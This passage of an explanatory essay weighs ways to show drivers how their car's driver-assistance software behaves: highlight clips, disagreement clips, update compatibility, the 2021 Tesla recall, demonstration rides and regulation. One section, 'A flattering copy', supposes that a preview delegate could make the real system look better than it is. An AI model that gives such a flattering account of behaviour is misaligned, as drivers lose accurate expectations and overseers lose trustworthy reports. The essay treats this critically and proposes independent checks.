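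Everyone then rated how likely they would be to take control in various situations. People who had seen the critical states were more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). Neither of the other groups made this distinction. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not statistically significantly, so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed most of the benefit. Rating the likelihood of taking control is closer to supervising a car than answering a quiz would be, but participants never had to take the wheel in time.

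People who had seen critical states were also less likely than the other groups to take control from either policy. Huang and colleagues present this as greater trust, which is reasonable for the better policy. But with a policy that crashes in simple situations, it could mean that the driver waits too long to take over.

### Dangers that the system doesn't recognise

A company can't use a system's own action values to find a danger that the system doesn't detect. If the software in the example fails to detect a stopped lorry, its action values will be the same as for an empty road, with a gap of 0.4 between the best action and the average. The company's method will then leave the lorry out, although this is the situation the owner most needs to know about.

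Huang and colleagues expect people to draw the right conclusion from what the examples leave out. If none of them shows the car stopping for a lorry, the owner should suspect that the software doesn't treat this as important and should be ready to brake. Their other experiment suggests that people may find this hard. It tested 72 people using the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. The team put together sets of examples, most with a deliberate fault. Trust fell sharply when a set showed the paddle making a wrong move (p < 0.0001), but not significantly when a set left out balls that approached from above, which meant the policy would probably miss them.

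People in that second group tended to take control more often in the test, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11). A mistake in a picture is much easier to notice than a missing picture. A company that used critical states would therefore need to add examples from a human-written list, with a stopped vehicle near the top.

### Highlights from a long recording

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, made short videos from a similar idea. Their algorithm scores each moment of a simulated run by

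$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

and keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring moments. When it comes across a more important moment, it drops the least important one. It also keeps what happened just before and after, since a single frame tells a viewer little. For their tests, Amir and Amir ran 50 simulations for each system and kept five clips of 40 steps.

The choice of formula affects which situations count as important. Both braking situations in the invented example score 28 because one disastrous action is enough to give a high score. But a car on an ordinary road could nearly always steer into a barrier, so almost every moment might look important. Amir and Amir acknowledge this problem for systems with many possible actions. A later version subtracts the second-best value instead of the worst. The score is then 28 when braking is the only safe action, but only 1 when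 the car could also change lanes. This version finds emergencies with only one safe action, but may leave out a case where the driver would like to know whether the car brakes or swerves.

Amir and Amir tested their clips on 40 people with three computer players of Ms. Pac-Man. The players had trained for different lengths of time and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched clips of two players and chose one to play for them, earning a 10-cent bonus if they picked the better one. The odds of a right choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. For example, if 60 per cent of people chose correctly with random clips, about 78 per cent would do so with HIGHLIGHTS.

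The most important moments can be very similar, for example five narrow escapes from the same kind of ghost. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment with the most similar one already kept, so it can keep a less important moment that is different. In a test with 48 people, this multiplied the odds of choosing correctly between the two players closest in skill by 4.2, but made no significant difference for the easier pairs.

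People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they chose. In the first experiment, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries were clearly better at telling the middle player from the best one than people who saw random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers don't know what a short summary has left out. An owner who has watched five clips could easily overestimate how ready they are to supervise the car.

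Clips can also mislead viewers about how often things happen. Five near misses shown in a row make any driver look reckless, even if they happened over five years. Amir and Amir say that a summary should convey how likely each situation is. A carmaker could add a caption such as "about once in 2,000 miles".

The method also needs the system's action values, which an outside organisation is unlikely to get. *"Trust me on this": Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) describes estimating these values by training several networks on recordings of the system. The paper also considers another way to test a summary, which is to train an imitator on it and measure how well the imitator predicts the system's actions in new situations. This is closer to what a driver has to do than ranking moments by importance, provided people generalise in roughly the same way as the imitator.

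### Examples that reveal a driving style

No set of clips can include every situation, so viewers have to generalise. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) chose examples to help viewers do this. A driver who has learned that the car gives more weight to progress than to keeping its distance can predict what it will do at a junction that no clip showed.

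They described a car's objectives as a weighted sum:

$$R = \theta_1\phi_1 + \theta_2\phi_2 + \dots + \theta_5\phi_5$$

The five features $\phi$ measured closeness to another car, acceleration, departure from the initial speed, turning, and distance from the goal. The weights $\theta$ determine the driving style. The team then modelled how a viewer's beliefs about the weights change after watching the car take paths $\xi_1$ to $\xi_n$:

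$$P(\theta \mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$$

Suppose a viewer first thinks a car is equally likely to be pushy or cautious. Both kinds would move into an empty lane in the same way, so watching that doesn't help the viewer tell which kind it is. If there's another car in the lane, a pushy car might merge ahead of it 90 per cent of the time and a cautious one 20 per cent. After seeing the car merge ahead, the viewer should think it pushy with a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82 per cent. The algorithm searches for examples like the second.

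Modelling a real viewer is the hard part. A perfect reasoner would need only one example, because tiny details of the car's path would rule out every other set of weights, but people can't see such details. The model that worked best in the tests assumed that viewers rule out a set of weights only if it would have produced a visibly different path.

Participants saw examples from a simulated three-lane highway with one other car. For each of six new situations, they predicted which of four paths the self-driving car would take and rated their confidence. A right answer added to the score in proportion to confidence, and a wrong one subtracted from it. Like AutoPreview's timing test, this measures how well people predict the car's behaviour, but it tests where the car goes rather than when it acts.

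The team recruited 287 people across three rounds and kept the answers of the 242 who passed an attention check. Examples chosen using the best model of a viewer worked better than the single example chosen for a perfect reasoner (p = 0.025), but not significantly better than random ones (p = 0.23). Showing more examples made no difference by itself.

The most useful finding, from an analysis of people's mistakes, was that those who had seen the car merge ahead of another car but never behind one tended to think it always merged ahead. They then did worse at predicting merges behind than if they had seen no merging at all. When Huang and colleagues made sure the examples included both kinds of behaviour, their method did beat random examples (p = 0.049). They note that this p-value isn't corrected for the number of comparisons they made, so the advantage may not be real. The warning about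 one-sided examples rests on a strong correlation and seems more solid.

An owner who is updating the software also has beliefs about how the old version drives. A paper on Bayesian summaries in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) criticises methods such as HIGHLIGHTS for ignoring what a person already believes. For example, someone who has driven version 14 for a year doesn't need a clip of behaviour that the update left unchanged.

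### Clips where two systems disagree

A simple way to leave out unchanged behaviour is to show only moments where the old and new software would act differently. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) describes an algorithm that finds such moments for any two systems.

One system, the leader, drives in a simulator. At every step, the algorithm also works out what the second system would do. When the two choose different actions, the second system takes over for a few steps. The algorithm records where it ends up, then returns to the point of disagreement and lets the leader continue. It then repeats the process with the roles reversed, because each leader gets into different situations.

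Many disagreements don't matter. If one system passes a lorry on the left and the other on the right, they may soon be in the same place. The algorithm therefore ranks disagreements by how differently they turn out:

$$\mathrm{Im} = \left|V(s^{L}_{+h}) - V(s^{D}_{+h})\right|$$

Here $s^{L}_{+h}$ and $s^{D}_{+h}$ are the situations that the leader and the other system reach after $h$ steps. $V$ puts the two systems' estimates of how good a situation is on the same scale and adds them. A disagreement ranks highly when both systems rate one of these situations as good and the other as bad.

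A delegate preview is a limited version of this procedure in which the human driver is always the leader. It shows the target's decisions wherever they differ from the driver's, but the target never branches off or takes a turn as leader. In a simulator the target can do both, so the full procedure can cover situations that the owner's driving wouldn't create.

Amitai and Amir compared their clips with HIGHLIGHTS in two experiments. In the first, 74 people judged which of two computer players was better at Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. People who saw the clips of disagreements did significantly better for all three pairs of players. HIGHLIGHTS misled many of those who saw its summaries. Its summary of the best player included a clip of the frog hopping back and forth between logs, which made the player look indecisive, although its average score was about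 twice that of either rival.

The second experiment is more relevant to drivers but gave weaker results. Forty-five people watched pairs of simulated cars on a highway and said which car showed more of a certain trait, such as keeping its distance. For one pair, people did significantly better with disagreement clips (p = 0.014), mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. For the other pair, they did somewhat worse with disagreement clips on one question, though not significantly. Neither experiment found a significant difference in confidence or satisfaction, so a carmaker would learn little about which clips work by asking customers which ones they liked.

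Disagreement clips also miss flaws that both versions share. The algorithm can find the difference if version 14 brakes for stopped lorries and version 15 doesn't, but if neither brakes, there is no disagreement to find and the owner learns nothing about the danger.

### Detecting an update that makes things worse

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) applied the idea to a system that changes over time in *Assessing Policy Updates*. Participants watched a simulated character collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, and corrected moves they disagreed with. The program then offered a new policy that matched their corrections better, though the team told participants it could still be worse overall. In each of five rounds, participants accepted or rejected the update, except for a control group that got the update automatically with only a notice.

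The other groups saw the old and new policies side by side. One group saw them on the board they had just corrected, one on a random board, and one on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. Seeing the board with the largest difference significantly improved people's ability to tell whether an update had helped or harmed. It also made them less likely to assume that their corrections had improved the character. At the end, participants chose whether they or the character would play a round for a cash bonus, which is a more serious measure of trust than a rating.

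The method needs an agreed score to find the board with the biggest difference. On the grid, a blue ball was worth 4 points and lava was worth minus 3. Driving has no agreed score, and owners disagree about how much time to give up for a more cautious gap. A carmaker could still use separate measures, such as the hardest braking or the smallest gap, and show the biggest change in each. Choosing examples only by the company's overall score would hide changes that the company considers improvements but some owners don't.

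Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tried a technique from mathematics teaching in which pupils correct a wrong answer and explain the mistake. Participants learned the rules, or policy, behind each of two simulated robots on small grids, one of which delivered packages while avoiding mud. Three groups took different kinds of practice test. In the new kind, people watched the robot behave wrongly and corrected its path to the one it would really take. The findings suggest that watching wrong examples and explaining their reasoning help people remember a policy for longer.

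For a driver, the exercise could be a clip of the car braking smoothly for a stopped lorry, with the question "Is this what your car would do?" The correct answer would be no, because the car would drive straight on. This is much harder to skim than a sentence in a release note, but a driver who remembers the clip and forgets the correction would expect the car to brake when it won't. The grids contained nothing that could hurt anyone, so the thesis can't show how often this would happen.

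### Manuals, tutorials and virtual reality

Carmakers already teach drivers with manuals, and an interactive tutorial involves more than reading. In 2019 Yannick Forster and others compared the two in a driving simulator with 24 people. One group studied an owner's manual, one worked through an interactive tutorial, and one received only general information about the automation. Both the manual and the tutorial improved people's understanding of the system and how well they operated it. With about eight people per group, the experiment could detect only large effects, so it provides little evidence about whether a tutorial is better than a manual.

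Knowing which mode is on and which button to press would have helped some of the drivers who thought Autosteer was still working. That knowledge is different from being able to predict when the car will pull out around a lorry. A manual can state a rule such as "the system may not brake for stationary vehicles", but classroom training in such rules wasn't enough for many of the Volvo drivers.

Practice comes closer to the real task. In 2018, Daniele Sportillo and others trained 60 people with a manual, a fixed driving simulator or a virtual-reality headset. All of them then drove in a more advanced simulator, where the car signalled them to take over. People who had practised took back control faster than those who had only read the manual. This result is more valuable than a quiz score because it measures driving. But the study tested responses to a warning, whereas a Level 2 car may drive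 towards an obstacle without one, and a driver who has learned to respond faster to warnings can still fail to act without one.

A headset could also let drivers practise handling silent failures. The company could put them behind a simulated car that swerves to reveal a stopped vehicle, have the software do nothing, and repeat the exercise with different vehicles and roads. Each driver could safely experience in ten minutes an event that might otherwise occur once in years. The software in the headset would have to behave like the version in the car, because drivers taught with a generic autopilot might learn that automation sometimes fails without learning when theirs does.

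Accuracy also matters for the other forms of teaching. In the study by Beggiato and Krems, trust fell steadily among drivers whose description had left out the system's problems. A tutorial for last year's software could have the same effect if an update introduced a new problem.

### Demonstration rides and free trials

Customers can also learn how a system behaves from a demonstration drive. In March 2024 Elon Musk told Tesla's staff in North America to take buyers on a short trip with FSD before handing over the car, and Tesla began offering owners a free month of the software. A ride with an employee at the wheel is realistic and fairly safe for the customer. But during a free trial, owners have to supervise software they don't yet understand, a situation AutoPreview's designers wanted to avoid.

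The trouble with a ride is how little happens on it. Suppose a certain problem occurs at random, on average once every $d$ miles. The chance of meeting it at least once in $m$ miles is

$$P = 1 - e^{-m/d}$$

A ten-mile ride has a 2 per cent chance of showing a problem that occurs once every 500 miles on average, while 1,000 miles of driving in a month has an 86 per cent chance. A smooth ride is weak evidence that the car rarely causes problems, because 5 per cent of ten-mile rides would go smoothly even if it caused one every 3.3 miles on average. These figures assume that problems occur at random, but many depend on a particular kind of junction, light or roadworks. If the dealer's route has no such junction, the customer won't see the problem however often they repeat the drive.

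Several experiments with selected examples included something like a demonstration ride for comparison, and it did badly. In the Pac-Man study, one set of clips came from the beginning of the recording, which Amir and Amir liken to watching a system until you run out of time. The odds of choosing the better player were 12 times as high with the HIGHLIGHTS clips as with these opening clips. For the pair of players that should have been easiest to tell apart, the opening clips were misleading, apparently because the best player took more risks early on. In the critical-states study, people who watched one minute of continuous driving didn't distinguish between the two policies when deciding whether to take control.

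One route is also likely to give one-sided examples. If the car merges ahead of other traffic three times on the ride, the customer may conclude that it always does. According to Huang and colleagues' results, they might then predict the opposite case less accurately than someone who had never seen the car merge. The dealer could help by also showing two or three clips of what the car does when it can't get ahead.

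A passenger learns things that no clip conveys well, such as how hard the car brakes and whether its driving makes them feel sick. That may be most of what someone wants to know when deciding whether they like the software, but it is poor preparation for supervising the car's driving.

### Whether people would make the effort

Shen and colleagues object to offline study mainly because they think people won't make the effort. They cite both critical states and HIGHLIGHTS among the methods that "require extra effort to explore". This objection seems fair for tools that make users search recordings themselves, but less fair for methods that select the clips for them. Amir and Amir limited the number of clips because people might give up on a long recording. Ten clips of ten seconds take less than two minutes to watch, while a driver has to attend to a delegate on every trip.

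Shen and colleagues say that this research on critical states inspired them to announce only lane changes. Their delegate therefore depends on someone deciding in advance which actions matter, much as the clips do.

The group's survey found that most respondents rarely or never check release notes, which is some evidence that people avoid reading. They might still watch a video of their own car nearly hitting something. The experiments can't show whether people would watch such clips without being paid, because Amir and Amir paid participants $1.50 plus a bonus and Amitai and Amir paid $3. The AutoPreview participants weren't choosing whether to spend their free time on a preview either.

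A carmaker could require owners to watch the clips before it activates new software, as many companies already do with safety notices. Owners could still let the clips play without paying attention. Asking them a few questions such as "What will the car do next?" would help, because the carmaker could show another example after a wrong answer.

A better objection to offline study is that it asks people to think hard. Huang and colleagues concede that critical states place "significant responsibility and mental burden" on the user, who has to know what good driving looks like and notice what is missing. Two minutes of difficult inference may be less useful to an owner than a week of simple messages, though no experiment has compared the two.

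### The methods compared

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the studies above and on the AutoPreview experiments.

| Method | Effort | Safety while learning | Realism | Rare events | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate during the owner's drives | Little study, but attention on every trip | Owner has control, but messages may distract | High | Only those the owner meets | Very weak: ten people predicted lane changes from video |
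| Critical states and HIGHLIGHTS | A few minutes | No road risk | Low | Good for dangers the system recognises, poor for others | Moderate for judging systems, mostly in games |
| Examples of driving style | A few minutes | No road risk | Low | Depends on including opposite cases | Moderate: 242 people predicted paths, with mixed results |
| Disagreement clips | A few minutes | No road risk | Low | Good for changes, none for faults both versions share | Strong in one game, weak for driving |
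| Manual or tutorial | Reading or exercises | No road risk | Low | Any that the company describes | Weak: 24 people, knowledge and operation |
| Virtual-reality practice | A session with equipment | No road risk | Moderate | Any that the company can simulate | Moderate: 60 people, takeovers after a warning |
| Demonstration ride | A short visit | Good with an employee at the wheel | High | Very poor | Indirect and unfavourable |
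| Free trial | None beyond driving | Poor for a new user | Highest | Better, but left to chance | Indirect |

A delegate and a set of clips would compensate for some of each other's weaknesses. The clips could cover situations an owner may not encounter in a month of commuting, such as stopped vehicles, takeover requests and the biggest changes since the last version. The delegate could show routine behaviour on roads the owner knows. Owners who watched the clips first would also have a better idea of what a blank display might mean when they brake for a stationary car.

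## Previews for software updates and for choosing a car

Shen and colleagues suggest that an owner could run a delegate before installing an update, and that a shopper could run several to compare brands. The case for updates is stronger because the owner already has beliefs about how the car drives, and new software can suddenly make those beliefs wrong.

### More accurate but less predictable

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses software to predict which patients will return to hospital. The software is right 95 per cent of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98 per cent of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may treat some of them wrongly. Bansal and colleagues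 mention over-the-air updates to Tesla's Autopilot as a similar problem.

They call an update compatible with a user's mental model if the new version is right wherever the user trusts the system and the old version was right. A developer with many users can't track what each of them believes, so the group also defines a score that leaves beliefs out:

$$C(h_1,h_2) = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}$$

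Here $h_1$ is the old version and $h_2$ the new one. If the new version makes no new errors, the score is 1.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether compatibility matters by paying online workers to play a game in which they sorted 150 objects into defective and non-defective, with advice from an AI named Marvin. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting good advice and lost 16 cents for accepting bad advice. They could also ask for the correct answer, which earned them nothing. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time at first, and its errors followed a pattern that workers could learn, such as always being wrong about blue squares.

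Halfway through, some workers got a new Marvin that was right 85 per cent of the time. The workers did better if it made no new errors (for example, if it was now wrong only about small blue squares). If it made errors of a new kind, they did worse than workers who had kept the less accurate Marvin.

The payments show how this can happen. A worker who has learned the old Marvin's errors perfectly accepts 80 good answers in every 100 objects and earns $3.20. Suppose all 15 of the new Marvin's errors are on objects that the worker used to trust, and the worker carries on as before. The earnings for 100 objects are then

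$$65 \times \$0.04 - 15 \times \$0.16 = \$0.20$$

This worst case lasts only until the worker notices. In the experiment, performance levelled off again after the disruption. But the game showed workers the result after every object, while a driver may go weeks without encountering a situation in which an update has changed the autopilot's behaviour.

Ordinary training does nothing to stop a new version of a model from making errors that the old one didn't. Bansal and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version was clearly better overall, but it was right on only 40 per cent of the cases that the first had got right. For two versions of a carmaker's software, the cases each gets right should overlap far more, because the company trains both on huge amounts of data.

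The group's remedy is to add a penalty for new errors during training:

$$L_c = L + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[h_1(x) = y]\,L$$

$L$ is the usual penalty for the new version's prediction on case $x$, and the bracketed term is 1 if the old version gave the correct answer $y$ and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda = 2$, a mistake on a case that the old version got right counts three times as much as any other. Bansal and colleagues found that developers could make an update somewhat more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but that high compatibility could reduce accuracy a lot.

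*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting the update to each user. This would be impractical for a carmaker, which would have to test a different version for every owner.

### Fewer errors in a worse place

In an invented example, a car owner has learned that the old version of the autopilot struggles at roadworks, so they always take over there and let the car handle everything else.

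| Situation | Times it occurs | Old version's errors | New version's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks | 100 | 40 | 5 |
| Van merging ahead | 100 | 0 | 15 |
| Everything else | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 | 20 |

The update halves the number of errors. But the old version never surprised this owner, and the new one will surprise them 15 times if they keep their old habits. For an owner who had let the old version drive through roadworks, errors fall from 40 to 20. The same update can therefore make one driver safer and another less safe, depending on what each had learned.

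The compatibility score hides the problem. If the new version's five errors at roadworks are among the old version's 40, the score is 945 / 960, or 0.984. This looks excellent, but two accurate versions can't get a low score. If the old version is right in a share $p_1$ of cases and the new one in a share $p_2$, then

$$C \ge \frac{p_1 + p_2 - 1}{p_1}$$

With shares of 0.96 and 0.98, the score can't fall below 0.979, even if all of the new version's errors are new. (Bansal and colleagues write that the score would be 0 in that case, but this doesn't follow from their formula.) An owner would learn more from the score for merging vans alone, which is 0.85, or from being told that 15 of the 20 remaining errors are new.

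The score also leaves out changes that aren't errors. If the old version always merged behind a van and the new one merges ahead of it, both may be safe, but the owner will expect the wrong thing. How often the two versions do the same thing is more relevant to someone trying to predict the car.

A delegate of the new version could reveal the problem with vans before the owner installs it. If the owner meets ten merging vans during the preview, the chance that the new version would fail with at least one is

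$$1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 0.80$$

If the new version failed with only one van in 100, the chance would be about 10 per cent. Both figures assume that the delegate copies the failures and that the owner's driving doesn't prevent them from showing.

### The Tesla update of October 2021

A fault in a 2021 Tesla software update, rather than a new driving style, changed how cars braked. Tesla released version 2021.36.5.2 late on Saturday 23 October to owners who were trying an early version of Full Self-Driving. By the next morning, they were reporting false collision warnings and sudden emergency braking. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) covers 11,704 cars that had received the update.

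The problem occurred because two chips lost communication when a car woke from a standby mode in which one of them had been asleep. The neural networks that process video on that chip then ran less consistently, and the software could register other vehicles as having a negative velocity. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that hadn't installed it. On affected cars, it switched off the collision warnings and emergency braking, restored an earlier version, or both. It began sending out a corrected version on the Monday. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

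A trained delegate probably wouldn't have warned anyone, because Tesla would have trained it on recordings of the software working normally, so it would not have copied a fault between two chips. Running the new software in the background, on the same chips, would have had a better chance of revealing the fault. An owner might then have seen "the new software would brake hard here" on an open road, without the car braking.

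Shen and colleagues mention in a footnote that companies could use previews to collect early feedback on test versions. The October update supports this idea, because Tesla's customers found the fault within a day, but only when their cars braked for no reason.

### Several brands in the same traffic

Shen and colleagues imagine a car shopper whose current car runs delegates from three companies at once. Their diagram shows all three responding to the same accident ahead. This is an advantage over test drives, which never involve the same traffic, so a shopper can't tell whether one car drove more smoothly or just had an easier road.

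The group judges "BrandA" the best of the three because its action is "the earliest and the most efficient". Acting early is a poor criterion by itself because software that brakes for shadows will often also be the earliest to brake for a real accident. The shopper also needs to know what each delegate announces when nothing is wrong.

Each company would have to supply a delegate that works with the sensors in the shopper's car, and state which software version and settings it copies and on which kinds of road the real system operates. The companies would also have to agree on a list of manoeuvres and on when each one starts. If one company counts a lane change from when the indicator comes on and another from when the wheels cross the line, the first company's system will seem to act several seconds sooner. Some companies may refuse to take part because a rival could run the delegate on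 thousands of hours of recordings and learn how their system drives.

Different sensors can also reverse the ranking. Suppose Brand A's cars use radar and cameras, while Brand B's use only cameras. The shopper's car has one camera, so A's delegate loses more information than B's. Out of 100 cases where a car should brake, the results might be as follows.

| | Brand A | Brand B |
|---|---|---|
| Real system brakes in time | 98 | 95 |
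| Of these, cases the delegate misses | 8 | 1 |
| Delegate announces braking in time | 90 | 94 |

The shopper would conclude that B is safer, even though A is safer. Publishing each delegate's error rate would at least show that a difference of four cases is too small to trust.

### A flattering copy

A company selling a car has a reason to supply a delegate that drives better than the real system. The delegate never controls anything, so its mistakes don't cause crashes, and the shopper can't compare it with the real system until after buying the car.

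A company could make a delegate that flatters the real system without meaning to deceive anyone. Engineers who want fewer false alerts might make the delegate announce takeover requests only when it is very certain, which makes the real system seem to need less help. They might remove hesitant lane changes from the training data as noise. If they train ten delegates and the marketing department chooses one, it will probably choose the smoothest.

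In a survey by Economist Enterprise, published in July 2026 and financed by the brake maker Brembo, two-thirds of the transport specialists believed that advertising overstated what driver assistance can do. The survey covered more than 1,000 specialists in ten countries, and 30 per cent named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems, according to The Straits Times' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds*. These are opinions, not crash data, and Brembo sells safety equipment. Still, a company that exaggerates its system's abilities in advertisements may well do the same in a delegate.

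### How an independent body could check a delegate

A testing body would need the delegate and a car that runs the real system. Testers should download the delegate as a customer would, because the company could otherwise send them a better copy. They would then let the real system drive on routes the company didn't know in advance, record the sensor data, and run the delegate on the recordings. They could compare each of the delegate's announcements with what the car did next.

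These drives would contain only situations that arise when the real system is driving, but customers use a delegate while driving themselves. Testers should therefore also create situations by hand. On a track, a tester could drive towards a dummy car, switch the system on at 60 metres, and repeat the run at 40 and 25 metres. Each time, the delegate's prediction should match what the system does.

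Rare events require a lot of runs. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a delegate is wrong about stopped vehicles less than once in 100 times, testers need $n$ runs without a single error, where

$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge 299$$

The body should also publish separate figures for errors that make the system look better than it is and errors that don't. Suppose the real car fails to brake in 10 of 100 runs. One delegate predicts braking every time. Another correctly predicts all 10 failures but also predicts 10 that don't happen. Both have a fidelity of 90 per cent, but an owner who learned from the first would wait for the car to brake when it wasn't going to.

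Frequent updates are the biggest practical obstacle. Tesla replaced its faulty version of October 2021 within two days, and no outside body could finish 299 runs in that time. Customers' cars could do part of the testing by running the delegate alongside the real system after an update and sending every mismatch to the testing body. The results would come too late for the first owners to install the update, but they would soon expose a company whose delegates regularly drove better than the real system.

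ASEAN NCAP, South-East Asia's car-safety rating programme, includes scores for drives on public roads in its *Evaluation Protocol for Intelligent Driving Assistance*. In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has rated how well driver-assistance systems keep drivers attentive. A shopper can use ratings like these to avoid a bad system, but two cars with the same score may behave quite differently when a van merges.

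Shen and colleagues object that outside tests are hard to extend to many situations and brands. Checking delegates would have the same difficulty. It would be worth the trouble mainly because each driver could then use the delegate on their own roads. A body that already drives cars on public roads could start by recording the sensor data from those drives.

### Displays that already show part of a preview

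The closest existing product to a delegate may be openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software from the company comma.ai. It shows a camera view of the road with its model's predicted path drawn on top, even when a person is driving. It can also run in a "dashcam" mode, in which it doesn't control the car.

This avoids copying errors, because the driver sees the output of the real model. But the driver has to work out whether a slight bend in the line shown on the road means a lane change or a wide berth for a cyclist. On some cars, openpilot steers while the car's own cruise control manages the speed, so the line can't show when the car would brake. The driver also sees only the version already installed, which doesn't help them decide whether to install the next one.

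In December 2019 Tesla gave some owners a "Full Self-Driving Visualization Preview". The screen displayed traffic lights, stop signs and some road markings that the car had detected. Despite the name, it didn't show what the car would do. Tesla's cars didn't then stop for the lights on the screen, and the company warned owners about this. A driver who sees a red light on the display could easily assume the car will stop for it.

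A display of detections can still reveal an error that a delegate would leave unclear. If a stopped lorry is missing from the screen, the driver immediately has a reason to doubt the software, whereas "keep speed" on a delegate's display might mean only that the car would brake later.

### What companies must tell drivers

Since January 2023, section 24011.5 of the California Vehicle Code has required every new passenger car with a Level 2 feature to come with a "distinct notice" that names the feature and clearly describes its functions and limitations. California DMV's *Consumer Notices for Semiautonomous Vehicles* (2023) adds that manufacturers must give dealers recommended wording for the notice. Section 24011.5 also bans names and marketing that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous.

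The duty also covers software updates, but only those that add a partial-automation feature. An update that changes how an existing feature merges seems to need no notice, however large the change. In the invented example, the company could therefore give the owner the new version without mentioning vans.

The United Nations rules, which many countries outside the United States use to approve cars, go further. The original text of UN Regulation No 171 on driver control assistance systems, available on EUR-Lex, requires manufacturers to provide clear, free information that a non-technical reader can understand, on matters such as the system's capabilities, its limits and how the car behaves at those limits. Manufacturers may use documents, videos or a website.

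The same regulation also requires the car to show its behaviour, but only while the system is in use. The car must inform the driver of manoeuvres it plans to start by itself, where possible at least three seconds ahead. This helps a supervising driver, but if the software fails to detect a stopped lorry, the driver gets no warning because the car has not planned a manoeuvre in response.

In June 2026, countries adopted further amendments to Regulation 171, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also records that, during drafting, Norway's representative worried that allowing more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres started by the system might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. Drivers also have more to predict when the car makes more decisions itself.

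China's mandatory standard for combined driver assistance, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, includes rules on user instructions and user training, according to Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026). These rules could affect many people, since Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* reports that 70 per cent of new passenger cars in China now have such systems. Training could mean a quiz about the rules or practice at predicting what the car will do. The crashes among the trained Volvo drivers are a reason to prefer practice at prediction.

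A company can meet a duty to inform with one sentence, such as "the system may not brake for stationary vehicles". A duty to show behaviour would require it to let the driver see the car approach a stationary vehicle and keep going without braking. Lawmakers have an understandable reason to prefer the duty to inform, because an official can check a notice by reading it, while checking a preview takes a test track and hundreds of runs. A modest intermediate step would be to require a short clip of each situation in which an update changes what the car does, including those where the old version did better.
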